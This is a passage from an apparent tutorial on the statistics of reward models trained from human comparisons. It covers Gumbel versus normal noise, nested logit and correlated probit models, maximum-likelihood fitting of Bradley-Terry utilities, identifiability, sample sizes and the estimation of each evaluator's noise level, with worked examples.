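Choices among several answers can lead to worse errors. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment with questions such as whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer these briefly, and GPT-4 more informatively. When most annotators preferred GPT-4's answers, the reward model ranked the two correctly if each query contained one answer from each model, but scored GPT-3.5 higher if each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers.

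For example, suppose 70% of evaluators want the informative style and choose at random among the three GPT-4 answers, while the other 30% want the short answer. The short answer then wins 30% of the time and each GPT-4 answer wins 23.3%. A softmax model fits these shares by giving the short answer a lead of 0.25 noise scales, so it predicts that the short answer would win 56% of direct comparisons with any one GPT-4 answer, when it would actually win 30%.

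Splitting each best-of-four choice into three pairs, with the winner beating each loser, gives the same wrong 56%. Full rankings are safer, because 70% of evaluators rank each GPT-4 answer above the GPT-3.5 one and splitting the rankings into pairs preserves that share. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, warn that this conversion, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, may discard information and distort preferences, but in this example it prevents a distortion.

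Copies can also shift a reward model that learns only from separate comparisons. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding a copy of an existing answer should leave the entire learned reward function unchanged. Logistic fitting can fail this test when evaluators disagree. In the earlier example of three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, each answer usually beats one rival and loses to the other, so the fitted utilities are equal. If we add a copy of B and compare every pair equally often, A gains another opponent it usually beats, while C gains another it usually loses to. The fitted utility of A then rises about a third of a noise scale above that of C, although two-thirds of evaluators still prefer C to A.

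Near-copies violate the assumption of independent noise. If two answers differ only in one wrong digit, an evaluator's mood or taste affects both almost equally, so most of the noise cancels when they are compared. Suppose the correct answer would win 55% of the time if the noise were normal and independent. If the noise on the two answers instead has a correlation of 0.96, the standard deviation of the difference in noise is a fifth as large, and the correct answer wins about 73% of the time. A model that assumes independent noise would infer a utility gap five times too large, and that gap would be inconsistent with comparisons against an unrelated third answer.

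### Noise that similar answers share

The nested logit model keeps most of the convenience of Gumbel noise but lets answers in the same group share some of it. For A against B and its copy B′, the chance of choosing A is

exp(u_A/s)/(exp(u_A/s) + (exp(u_B/(λs)) + exp(u_B′/(λs)))^λ),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ = 1 the noise is independent, and as λ approaches 0 the copies share all of it. With equal utilities the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + 2^λ).

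| Noise on B and its copy | Picks A | Picks B | Picks the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (λ = 1) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Partly shared (λ = 0.5) | 0.414 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| Fully shared (λ near 0) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The modeler has to decide in advance which answers belong together. That is easy for exact copies but less so for paraphrases.

A correlated probit model can learn the similarities between answers from data, because its normal noise has a separate covariance for each pair of answers. But Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that comparisons of two answers cannot identify these covariances, while best-of-three choices identify both the utilities and the covariances, apart from the arbitrary zero point and unit. If all utilities are equal, every pair ties whatever the correlations are. But if "dog", "cat" and "feline" tie in every pair and "dog" wins half the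 three-way choices, the noise on "cat" and "feline" must be correlated. The proof excludes exact copies, so the modeler should remove those first. On several real datasets, the correlated model improved predictions of individual preferences.

### Normal and logistic curves compared

The choice between normal and Gumbel noise has little effect on ordinary comparisons of two distinct answers. The table compares the logistic curve with Φ(d/1.702), the normal curve rescaled to minimize the largest gap between them.

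| Utility gap d, in Gumbel noise scales | Logistic | Rescaled normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.961 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.9998 |

The curves differ by at most about one percentage point. Reducing the 95% margin of error to that size would take about 8,400 comparisons of one pair, and even then either curve could fit the data with a slightly different utility gap. Luce published a table in 1959 showing how similar the predictions are. Yellott adds that a third model, equivalent to exponential noise, fitted a large body of pairwise data about as well as these two.

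In the tails, the ratio between the logistic and normal curves matters more than the difference. At a utility gap of 6, the worse answer wins about once in 400 comparisons under the logistic curve and about once in 4,700 under the normal. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) says that both models are often the most accurate and easiest to use when utilities are close.

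Chains of comparisons distinguish the logistic and normal models better than single pairs do, because the models combine probabilities differently. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the logistic model predicts that C will beat A in 1.2% of comparisons, and the normal model predicts 0.5%. Detecting that difference takes thousands of comparisons, and a few careless clicks could also produce it.

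### Evidence about the shape of the noise

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for Gumbel noise more directly. Their method learns to classify items by asking people to rank several of them or pick the highest or lowest. They took human scores for the valence of words (how positive or negative they are) and the beauty of landscape photographs, then fitted linear models to predict the scores from lists of numbers that a neural network had produced for each word or photograph. They compared the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores, with a Gumbel distribution and its mirror image.

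The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve. For the Gumbel, it was 0.095 on word valence and 0.030 on image aesthetics. The mirror-image Gumbel fitted worse on both, at 0.136 and 0.123. The paper also gives the Gumbel distances as percentages, but in the reverse order, 3% and 9.5%. The decimals are probably right, since the text names the dataset for each.

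Neither result shows that the noise is Gumbel. With about 22,000 images in the photograph dataset, chance alone would rarely produce a distance above 0.01. The study did not test a normal distribution, which may have fitted the words better, since a Gumbel and a normal curve with the same mean and variance are only 0.071 apart.

The residuals also largely reflect the error of the straight line rather than an evaluator's noise, because the photograph scores are averages over many raters, and averaging cancels most of the variation between occasions and people. Evidence about noise in judgements of AI answers has to come from evaluators' choices between those answers.

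### Assuming less about the noise

*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, October 2026) presents a method that does not require knowing the exact noise distribution. It assumes independent, identically distributed noise with a log-concave density and a variance of at most a known limit V. Normal, Gumbel and logistic noise qualify, but distributions with very heavy tails do not.

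An evaluator ranks the same set of answers repeatedly, and the method counts how often each answer ranks above each of the others. If two answers' utilities differ by a small amount ε, the better one ranks above the other with probability at least 1/2 + ε/(2√(6V)) under any allowed noise distribution. The method collects rankings until it can detect a margin of that size, then orders the answers. With high probability, it misorders only answers whose utilities differ by less than ε.

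The number of rankings needed grows in proportion to V/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving ε roughly quadruples it. Alovisetti and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this growth rate in the worst case. The hard cases in their proof have Gumbel noise, which suggests that knowing the distribution would save only a constant factor. For Gumbel noise with s = 1, the guaranteed margin is 0.16ε and the true margin is about 0.25ε, so the method needs about 2.5 times as many rankings as it would with the true curve.

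If evaluators name only the winner, the number of evaluations needed rises to V/(P_min·ε²), where P_min is the winning probability of the least popular answer. The least popular goldfish poem wins 9% of the time, which multiplies the number needed by about 11.

A greater drawback is that the method ranks the options without estimating their utilities. A ranking may be enough to choose the best of ten chatbots, but a reward model also requires the sizes of the gaps between utilities. The modeler must also supply V, and since utility has no natural unit, only the ratio of V to ε² matters. The method still assumes independent noise, so near-copies remain a problem.

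### A rule for choosing

Gumbel noise is the better default for separate comparisons of two distinct answers. It gives a logistic curve, which is easy to fit, and careless clicks affect it less. Normal noise would rarely change the conclusions, but it is worth trying if the evaluators are careful and strongly favor one answer in many pairs, or if the model must later include correlations.

Projects where evaluators pick the best of several answers or rank them should first remove exact copies. They should then have evaluators compare some of the same answers in pairs, to check whether the odds between two answers change when a similar third one is added. If the odds don't change, Gumbel noise is still the best choice. If they do, nested logit suits cases where the groups of similar answers are obvious, and correlated probit suits cases where they are not and best-of-three choices are available.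 The log-concave method suits projects that need only an order and can collect repeated rankings of the same answers.

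## Fitting utilities from comparisons and fixing their units

With Gumbel noise, the unknowns are the utilities and the noise scale s. The standard way to estimate utilities is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed choices most probable.

### The likelihood and its gradient

Let w_ij be the number of times evaluators picked answer i over answer j, and let p_ij = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j)/s)) be the probability of that choice in the model. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor for each choice. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is

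ℓ = Σ w_ij·ln p_ij, summing over all ordered pairs.

Raising the utility of answer i changes ℓ at the rate

(1/s)·(W_i − Σ_j n_ij·p_ij),

where W_i is the answer's total number of wins and n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. The bracket is observed wins minus predicted wins. An answer that has won more often than the model predicts moves up, one that has won less often moves down, and the fit is complete when the two numbers agree for every answer. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) treats this "observed equals expected" rule as a general property of exponential families, a class of models in which a few totals contain everything the data reveal about the parameters. Here the totals are the win counts. Once the schedule of comparisons is fixed, the fitted utilities depend on how many times each answer won and not on which answers it beat.

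The log-likelihood has a single peak because the logistic loss is convex. The second derivative of each comparison's term with respect to the utility gap is −p(1 − p)/s², which is always negative. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, show that fixing a zero point then leaves exactly one best set of utilities, provided that the results connect the answers well enough, a condition explained later in this section.

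### Three answers and sixty comparisons

Suppose A beats B in 15 of 20 comparisons, B beats C in 14 of 20, and A beats C in 18 of 20. The win totals are 33 for A, 19 for B and 8 for C. Set u_C = 0 and s = 1, and write σ for the logistic function. The utilities then have to satisfy

20·σ(u_A − u_B) + 20·σ(u_A) = 33

20·σ(u_B − u_A) + 20·σ(u_B) = 19.

The equation for C is redundant because the wins must add up to 60. If all three utilities start at zero, the model predicts 20 wins for each answer, so the gradient is +13 for A, −1 for B and −12 for C. Gradient ascent then gives u_A = 2.07 and u_B = 0.91.

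| Pair | Observed wins | Predicted wins | Observed log-odds | Fitted utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 15 | 15.24 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| B over C | 14 | 14.24 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| A over C | 18 | 17.76 | 2.20 | 2.07 |

The fitted utilities cannot match all three comparisons exactly. The model requires the log-odds of A over C to equal the sum of the log-odds of A over B and B over C, but the observed sum is 1.95 and the direct comparison gives 2.20.

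If A had beaten B 13 times, B had beaten C 12 times and A had beaten C all 20 times, the win totals would still be 33, 19 and 8. The fitted utilities would be the same, but the predictions for individual pairs would be much further from the observed results, so we can't judge how well the model fits from the utilities alone.

The oldest method for solving such equations is Zermelo's. It works with strengths π = exp(u/s) and repeatedly replaces each one with

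W_i / Σ_j (n_ij/(π_i + π_j)).

With all strengths starting at 1, the first round gives u_A = 1.42 and u_B = 0.87 relative to C, and the second gives 1.76 and 0.95. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that the method always converges but can be slow. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) offers a variant that reaches the same solution, often in far fewer rounds. The difference in speed matters when ranking thousands of players, but with three answers both methods are effectively instant.

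### The reward-model loss

A reward model has too many answers to give each one its own utility, so a network computes a score r(x, y) from the prompt x and the answer y. Training minimises the average over all comparisons of

−ln σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)).

This is the negative of the log-likelihood above, divided by the number of comparisons, with the network's score in place of u and s set to 1. The formula rarely includes s, but *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the general form σ(gap/s) and lists s = 1 among the assumptions that lead to the standard version. Setting s to 1 doesn't reduce flexibility, since the network can produce scores of any size, but it puts the scores in units of the evaluators' noise.

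The gradient still depends on the difference between the observed choice and the model's prediction. For one comparison, it pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down with weight 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to that choice. The weight is 0.05 if the chosen answer leads by 3 and 0.95 if it trails by 3, so choices that the model rated unlikely, including careless ones, have the most influence. Liu and colleagues point out that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, training amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

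The likelihood also assumes that comparisons are independent, but pairs taken from the same ranking are not. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt for InstructGPT, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed the overfitting, but 36 pairs derived from nine noisy totals still contain less information than 36 independent comparisons, so error bars that treat the pairs as independent will be too narrow.

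### What comparisons leave undetermined

The probabilities stay the same if we add a constant to every utility or multiply the utilities and s by the same number. If s = 2 in the three-answer example, the fit becomes u_A = 4.14 and u_B = 1.81, twice the earlier values. The predicted win counts and the log-likelihood of −30.0 don't change, so we could not choose between the two fits by collecting more data of this kind.

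The location and scale of utility are not identifiable from comparisons. The usual convention is to set s = 1 and either give one answer a utility of zero or make the utilities add up to zero. InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero. Gaps divided by s, and ratios of gaps, are the same under any such choice. For example, A's lead over C is 2.29 times B's lead over C whether s is 1 or 2. But it is meaningless to say that A is "2.29 times as good" as B, because the ratio of their utilities depends on where the zero is.

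Raw scores from separately fitted datasets are therefore not comparable. Suppose a second team judges the same three answers and has the same utilities, but twice the noise. With s = 1, its fitted utilities will be near 1.03 for A and 0.45 for B. Someone comparing the two fits could conclude that the second team sees less difference between the answers, when it is only less consistent. Both explanations fit the second team's data equally well. If the teams have the same utilities, we can estimate the ratio of their noise scales by fitting both datasets together. Methods that estimate a separate scale for each evaluator rely on this.

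The same caution applies within one reward model. Developers usually collect comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, training supervises only the score differences within each prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a medical answer does not show that the poem is better. The data also don't support a rule such as "accept anything above 2" unless developers collect absolute ratings as well.

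Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, train AI models to fix software bugs. The model makes several attempts at each bug and judges them in pairs. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the judgments into scores that are meaningful only among attempts at the same bug, so the method subtracts the mean score for that bug and divides by the standard deviation before using the scores as rewards. This gives the scores the same mean and spread for every bug, but it does not put them on a common scale of quality, because attempts that barely differ on one bug end up as widely spread as attempts that differ greatly on another.

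### How much one comparison reveals

The amount of information that one comparison gives about a utility gap is

p(1 − p)/s².

This is the curvature of the log-likelihood with the sign reversed. A sharply curved peak pins the gap down, while a flat one allows many values. Information adds up over independent comparisons, so after n comparisons of one pair the standard error of the estimated gap (its typical size of error) is about s/√(n·p(1 − p)). To estimate the gap to within m, 19 times in 20, a project needs

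n = (1.96·s/m)² / (p(1 − p)).

The table applies this formula to two goals, a fixed margin of a quarter of a noise scale and a margin of 20% of the gap.

| True gap, in noise scales | Better answer wins | Information × s² | Comparisons for ±0.25 noise scales | Comparisons for ±20% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.235 | 262 | 1,635 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 313 | 489 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 586 | 229 |
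| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 1,361 | 237 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 3,480 | 340 |

For a fixed margin of error, close pairs need the fewest comparisons. Once one answer wins nearly every time, another win does little to show whether the gap is 4 or 5 noise scales. For a margin proportional to the gap, the pairs that need the fewest comparisons have a gap of about 2.4 noise scales, at which the better answer wins 92% of the time. The formula depends on p, which is unknown before data collection, so a project would start with a small pilot or a rough guess. The formula is also a large-sample approximation, and it becomes unreliable when the worse answer is expected to win only two or three times.

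At a utility gap of 1, doubling the noise scale s from 1 to 2 means that the same precision takes 3.3 times as many comparisons. The increase is less than fourfold because, although s² quadruples, p also moves closer to one half, which helps slightly.

When several answers are linked by comparisons, the utility gap between any two can be estimated more precisely by also using comparisons with the others. In the three-answer example, the 20 direct comparisons of A with B would alone give their gap a standard error of 0.53. The other 40 comparisons reduce it to 0.45 because A and B have both been compared with C. The 95% range for the gap is 0.28 to 2.04, and narrowing it to ±0.25 would take about 740 comparisons instead of 60.

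The choice of zero affects the standard errors of single utilities but not those of the gaps between them. With C fixed at zero, the standard errors are 0.51 for A, 0.43 for B and, by definition, none for C. If the utilities are made to add up to zero instead, the standard errors are 0.28, 0.24 and 0.28. Wu, Junker and Niezink proved that the sum-to-zero convention always gives the smallest total variance. They recommend it because fixing an answer with few comparisons at zero makes every other answer look uncertain.

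### When no finite fit exists

If A had won all 40 of its comparisons, its predicted wins would have to equal 40. No finite utility achieves that, so the log-likelihood keeps rising as u_A grows. Software will stop at some large value that depends on its settings, and the reported standard error will usually be very large. Unbeaten items are common in small datasets. With three comparisons per pair and the utilities fitted above, A would be unbeaten about 31% of the time.

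A group of answers can cause the same problem. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford showed that the problem does not arise if and only if, however one divides the answers into two groups, some answer in each group has beaten some answer in the other. Equivalently, if one draws an arrow from every winner to every answer it has beaten, the arrows must lead from any answer to any other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that a researcher can check this only after the results are in, and investigates which conditions on the comparison schedule and the utilities make it likely to hold.

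A more basic failure occurs when no answer in one group is ever compared with an answer in another. Adding a constant to all the utilities in one group then leaves the predictions for every observed comparison unchanged, so utilities can't be compared across the two groups, however many comparisons are made within each.

The best remedy for either failure is to collect comparisons that add the missing links. If that is impossible, Wu, Junker and Niezink suggest analysing the groups separately. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2004) gives a graph-based procedure for analysing an experiment even when some estimates are infinite.

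Another option is to subtract a penalty, (λ/2)·Σ u_i², from the log-likelihood. This is equivalent to assuming in advance that utilities follow a normal distribution around zero, and it gives every answer a finite utility. Wu, Zhao and colleagues use this penalty. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) adds a similar one on the scores of a reward model because the scores fluctuated widely during training.

The penalty supplies information that the comparisons lack, and the fitted utilities depend on its strength, λ. If A beats B three times out of three and s = 1, then λ = 1 gives a gap of 1.29 and a predicted win rate of 78%, while λ = 0.1 gives a gap of 2.96 and 95%. The penalty also removes the freedom to rescale. Doubling s without changing λ makes the penalty four times as strong relative to the noise, so a report of a penalised fit has to give both s and λ. If two groups are never compared with each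 other, the penalty makes each group's utilities average zero, which assumes that the groups are equally good on average.

### One comparison per answer

Reward-modeling datasets seem too sparse to meet these standards. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast them with data from Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The arena data they cite contain 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. A typical reward-modeling dataset has N/2 comparisons for N answers, so each answer appears only once. Each pair is then an isolated group with an unbeaten winner, so fitting a separate utility for each answer would lead to both failures.

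The fit works only because the network computes utilities from features that answers share, so a choice between two poems also helps estimate the utilities of other poems. Sun and colleagues proved that the predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true utility is a sufficiently smooth function of a known numerical representation of the text and training comes close enough to the lowest possible loss. Their bound on the error in a utility gap has p(1 − p) in the denominator, so the guarantee is weaker for pairs in which one answer is strongly favored, consistent with the information formula.

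A longer version of the work, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), attributes the noise to annotators' personal biases, which it assumes are independent across answers. This assumption is doubtful, because an annotator who dislikes couplets will be biased against every answer that uses them.

Sun and colleagues also question whether the Bradley-Terry form is necessary. A developer who generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one needs only the right order, so any increasing function of utility would work as the score. Sun and colleagues instead split each comparison into two examples, label the chosen answer a win and the rejected one a loss, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label. They use the classifier's log-odds of a win as the score.

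In the three-answer example, the win rates are 33/40 for A, 19/40 for B and 8/40 for C. Shifting their log-odds to put C at zero gives 2.94 for A and 1.29 for B, the same order as the Bradley-Terry fit but with gaps about 40% wider. Win rates also depend on which answers each one is compared with, so the method needs roughly random pairings. Otherwise, a good answer compared only with excellent ones would score too low.

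The experiments covered more than 12,000 runs, with six language models, two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and five random seeds. Existing reward models served as annotators. They chose the better answer with probability σ(β·gap), and raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowered their error rate from 38% to 5%. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to a prompt, and the annotator model scored that answer.

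With 40,000 comparisons, Bradley-Terry did better than classification when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Classification's performance fell less as errors increased, and it did better at the higher error rates. It also did consistently better at β = 1 with 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

The simulated annotators followed the logistic model exactly, so a wrong noise distribution cannot explain why Bradley-Terry did worse. A more likely reason is that the classifier performed better with limited, noisy data. Human error rates may well fall in the range where classification does better, since the three-day retest described earlier corresponds to an error rate of about 20%. But people's errors need not follow a logistic curve, and choosing the best of 500 candidates depends only on ordering them correctly.

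Other uses depend on the size of the gaps between utilities. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. The right choice depends on how much better or worse each outcome is. The method uses extra evidence of preference strength, such as how quickly an annotator answered compared with the same annotator's other answers. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley-Terry fit to reach the same accuracy. The Bradley-Terry loss remains a more natural choice than a classifier for a project that needs calibrated gaps, because a classifier's scores estimate win rates against the average opponent.

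Sun and colleagues also tested which pairs to compare. When they took the two middle-ranked answers out of ten for each prompt, the resulting reward models often failed to improve the chosen answers. This is compatible with the rule that close pairs are the most informative, because that rule concerns the gap between two particular answers. A reward model has to learn the weights on features, and the information about a weight is p(1 − p)/s² times the squared difference in that feature, which is almost zero when two answers are nearly identical. The useful pairs differ clearly without being one-sided, as in the last column of the sample-size table.

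Comparing answers to different prompts improved the results, most of all when answers to the same prompt were similar. Such comparisons also link the prompts' separate scales. The simulated annotators could compare these answers easily because they already assigned every answer a score, whereas a person may struggle to say whether a poem is better than an explanation of compound interest.

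## Estimating how noisy each evaluator is

A careful evaluator and a distracted one can agree about which answers are better and still differ in how often they pick them. To represent this, we can give each evaluator j a separate noise scale s_j while keeping one set of utilities for everyone. The chance that evaluator j picks answer X over answer Y becomes

P_j(X over Y) = σ((u_X − u_Y)/s_j) = σ(β_j·(u_X − u_Y)),

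where σ is the logistic function and β_j = 1/s_j is the evaluator's rationality parameter. It is more convenient to estimate β than s, because someone who chooses at random has β = 0 but an infinite s.

### Why only ratios can be learned

As with a single scale, multiplying every utility and every s_j by the same number doesn't change any choice probability. The data can therefore show that one evaluator is four times as noisy as another, but not how noisy either is in absolute terms.

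We can fix the unit of utility by setting one evaluator's scale to 1 or by choosing a fixed distance between two utilities. The second convention also works with a single evaluator. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) uses maximum likelihood to estimate one decision-maker's utility function and Gumbel scale together. The resulting scale is meaningful only relative to the unit of that utility function.

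Even estimating the ratio of two evaluators' noise levels requires that they have the same utilities and judge overlapping sets of answers. If one evaluator sees only poems and the other sees only medical answers, a nearly even split in the second evaluator's choices could come from noise or from answers of similar quality.

Giving each group its own utilities causes the same problem. The reward model in *Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns a temperature, or noise scale, for each group of values that people's judgements may reflect. But its scores also depend on the group, so each group has its own unit of utility, and we can't tell from the temperatures alone which group is noisier.

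### Calibration questions

The simplest way to estimate β is to ask questions for which the utilities are already known. Let d be the known gap between the better and the worse answer, and let y be 1 if the evaluator picks the better one and 0 otherwise. The likelihood then has a single unknown, and it peaks where

Σ d·(y − σ(β·d)) = 0, summing over the questions.

The estimate of β again makes the predicted results match the observed ones, with each question weighted by its gap. Suppose an evaluator answers ten questions with a gap of 1 and gets 7 right, then ten with a gap of 3 and gets 9 right. The estimate is β = 0.76, with a standard error of 0.32 and a 95% range of about 0.1 to 1.4. The ten questions with the wider gap supply 78% of the information.

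Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated β from 20 responses. They gave a person a known reward function to pursue in a small grid world, asked for feedback five times, and repeated this with three other reward functions. In simulations, rewards learned with the fitted β were about as accurate as those learned with the true β. When the simulated person was very noisy, they were much more accurate than those learned with the usual default of β = 1.

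Ghosal and colleagues chose this procedure for simplicity, not for practical use. A person can follow an assigned scoring rule in a grid world, but nobody knows the true utilities of two goldfish poems. People may also be more or less consistent when applying an assigned rule than when expressing their own taste. A project could take the utilities from an earlier panel of evaluators, but errors in those utilities tend to pull the estimated β towards zero.

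When we use an estimate of β, the utilities also have to be on the same scale as those used to estimate it. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) calibrate three COVID-19 tests, treating each as an evaluator that compares a healthy patient with an infected one. They obtain β = 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a PCR test, which correspond to success rates of 59%, 79% and 93% if the utility gap is 1. But in their simulated vaccine trial, a patient with no symptoms has a utility of 8 and one with a fever has 0.5. Across that gap of 7.5, β = 1.32 would make the antigen test right more than 99.99% of the time, so the simulated tests were probably far more reliable than the real ones.

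### Putting the same pair to everyone

If no utilities are known, we can ask every evaluator about the same pair many times. Evaluator j's log-odds of picking the better answer are β_j·d, where d is the unknown gap. Dividing one evaluator's log-odds by another's cancels the gap:

β_1/β_2 = ln(p_1/(1 − p_1)) / ln(p_2/(1 − p_2)).

Freedman and colleagues prove that when all evaluators compare the same pair of items, the log-odds of their choices determine each evaluator's β up to a shared scale factor. They also prove that knowing d, the difference in utility between the two items, would give the absolute values.

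Suppose evaluator A picks the better answer 44 times in 50 and evaluator B picks it 31 times in 50. The log-odds are ln(44/6) = 1.99 for A and ln(31/19) = 0.49 for B, so A's β is about four times B's. The standard error of a log-odds estimate is the square root of one over the number of wins plus one over the number of losses:

- for A, √(1/44 + 1/6) = 0.44
- for B, √(1/31 + 1/19) = 0.29

B's true log-odds could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to 1.06. Because that range includes zero, Fieller's method, a standard way to find the range of a ratio, gives a lower limit of about 1.6 for the ratio of A's β to B's but no upper limit. Dividing by the more consistent evaluator's log-odds is safer. B's β is then 0.25 times A's, with a 95% range of −0.04 to 0.64. The data show that B is noisier than A, but B could be only somewhat noisier or could be choosing completely at random.

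Estimating the ratio to within 20%, 95% of the time, would require each evaluator to judge this pair about 1,900 times. Nearly 90% of the uncertainty comes from B. With an easier pair, which A gets right 97% of the time, each evaluator would need only about 900 judgments, because B's choices would be further from 50/50.

Freedman and colleagues tested the method in simulation with two evaluators whose true β values were 0.01 and 1. The simulated system acted at random for 1,000 steps, some of which were questions to the evaluators. They then rescaled the estimates so that the larger was 1. Over 100 simulations the mean squared error was 0.061, which they describe as accurate. But that means a typical error of about 0.25 (the square root of 0.061), which is 25 times the smaller β. The test shows that the method can tell a nearly random evaluator from a fairly consistent one, but not that it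 can measure the hundredfold ratio between their β values.

### Fitting utilities and scales together

Ordinary datasets rarely contain calibration questions or hundreds of repeats, but they often contain many evaluators who have judged overlapping sets of answers. We can then estimate the utilities and the β values together by maximising

ℓ = Σ ln σ(β_j·(u_chosen − u_rejected)), summing over all comparisons.

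We can do this by starting with every β equal to 1 and fitting the utilities as usual. We then treat those utilities as known, calibrate each evaluator against them, restore the zero point and the unit, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. When we refit the utilities, we weight each evaluator's observed and predicted wins by that evaluator's β. In the example above, a choice by A would have about four times the weight of a choice by B.

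Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, apply this joint approach to preferences from several trainers. They assume that the trainers have the same utilities, and they recover the ratios of the trainers' β values from the choices alone, without calibration data. In their experiment, AI agents performed better when their rewards were these learned utilities than when they were utilities from a method that assumed equally rational trainers.

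*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) alternates small gradient steps on the utilities and the β values. The loss is convex in each set of values when the other is fixed, but not in both together, so the result can depend on the starting point. The paper's guarantee that the method converges to roughly the right values holds only if it starts near the true ones.

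The simulations had 20 items and nine evaluators, three of whom were more consistent than the rest. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the estimated and true orders. Tau is 1 when two orders agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair.

| β of the three evaluators | β of the other six | Comparisons per evaluator | One scale for all | Separate scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
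| 10 | 0.25 | about 300 | 0.879 | 0.964 |
| 10 | 0.25 | about 76 | 0.712 | 0.882 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | about 300 | 0.933 | 0.931 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | about 76 | 0.820 | 0.807 |

Estimating a separate noise scale for each evaluator helps a great deal when some evaluators are much noisier than others. When evaluators are equally noisy, estimating nine scales instead of one makes the ranking slightly worse, especially with little data.

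The gain was much smaller in a test with real people. Jin and colleagues asked 199 online workers to compare the populations of 15 countries, with 16 pairs per worker. The correlation with the true order was 0.752 with one noise scale for all workers and 0.790 with a separate scale for each, which means the methods ordered 92 and 94 of the 105 possible pairs correctly. For each method, they reported the result at the regularization strength that worked best against the true populations, which a project could not do without knowing the true answers.

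### Noisy judgement or guessing

Two well-known methods for rating evaluators estimate something other than a noise scale. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, an early and influential way to estimate scores and evaluator quality together. It gives each evaluator a probability η of agreeing with the true preference on a pair, where the Bradley-Terry model determines that preference at random:

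P_j(X over Y) = η_j·σ(u_X − u_Y) + (1 − η_j)·σ(u_Y − u_X).

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a method called BBQ. In their model, an evaluator makes an informed choice with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin:

P_j(X over Y) = q_j·σ(u_X − u_Y) + (1 − q_j)/2.

Substituting q = 2η − 1 turns the first formula into the second, so the two methods assume the same curve. The only difference is that q cannot be negative, which rules out evaluators with η below 0.5.

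Under this curve, an evaluator's error rate never falls below a fixed level, however obvious the choice is, whereas with only a noise scale it approaches zero as the utility gap grows. Evaluator B's 31 correct choices in 50 fit either explanation. If A never guesses, B could have a β about a quarter of A's, or could make an informed choice 32% of the time and guess otherwise. The two explanations predict different results on other pairs.

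| A picks the better answer | B picks it, if B has a lower β | B picks it, if B sometimes guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.552 | 0.563 |
| 0.88 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 0.99 | 0.756 | 0.655 |
| 0.999 | 0.845 | 0.658 |

Clicking without reading and finding quality hard to judge produce almost indistinguishable results on close pairs, so the comparisons should include some easy pairs to tell the two apart. Someone who clicks without reading will get many of the easy pairs wrong, while someone who reads carefully but finds quality hard to judge will get most of them right.

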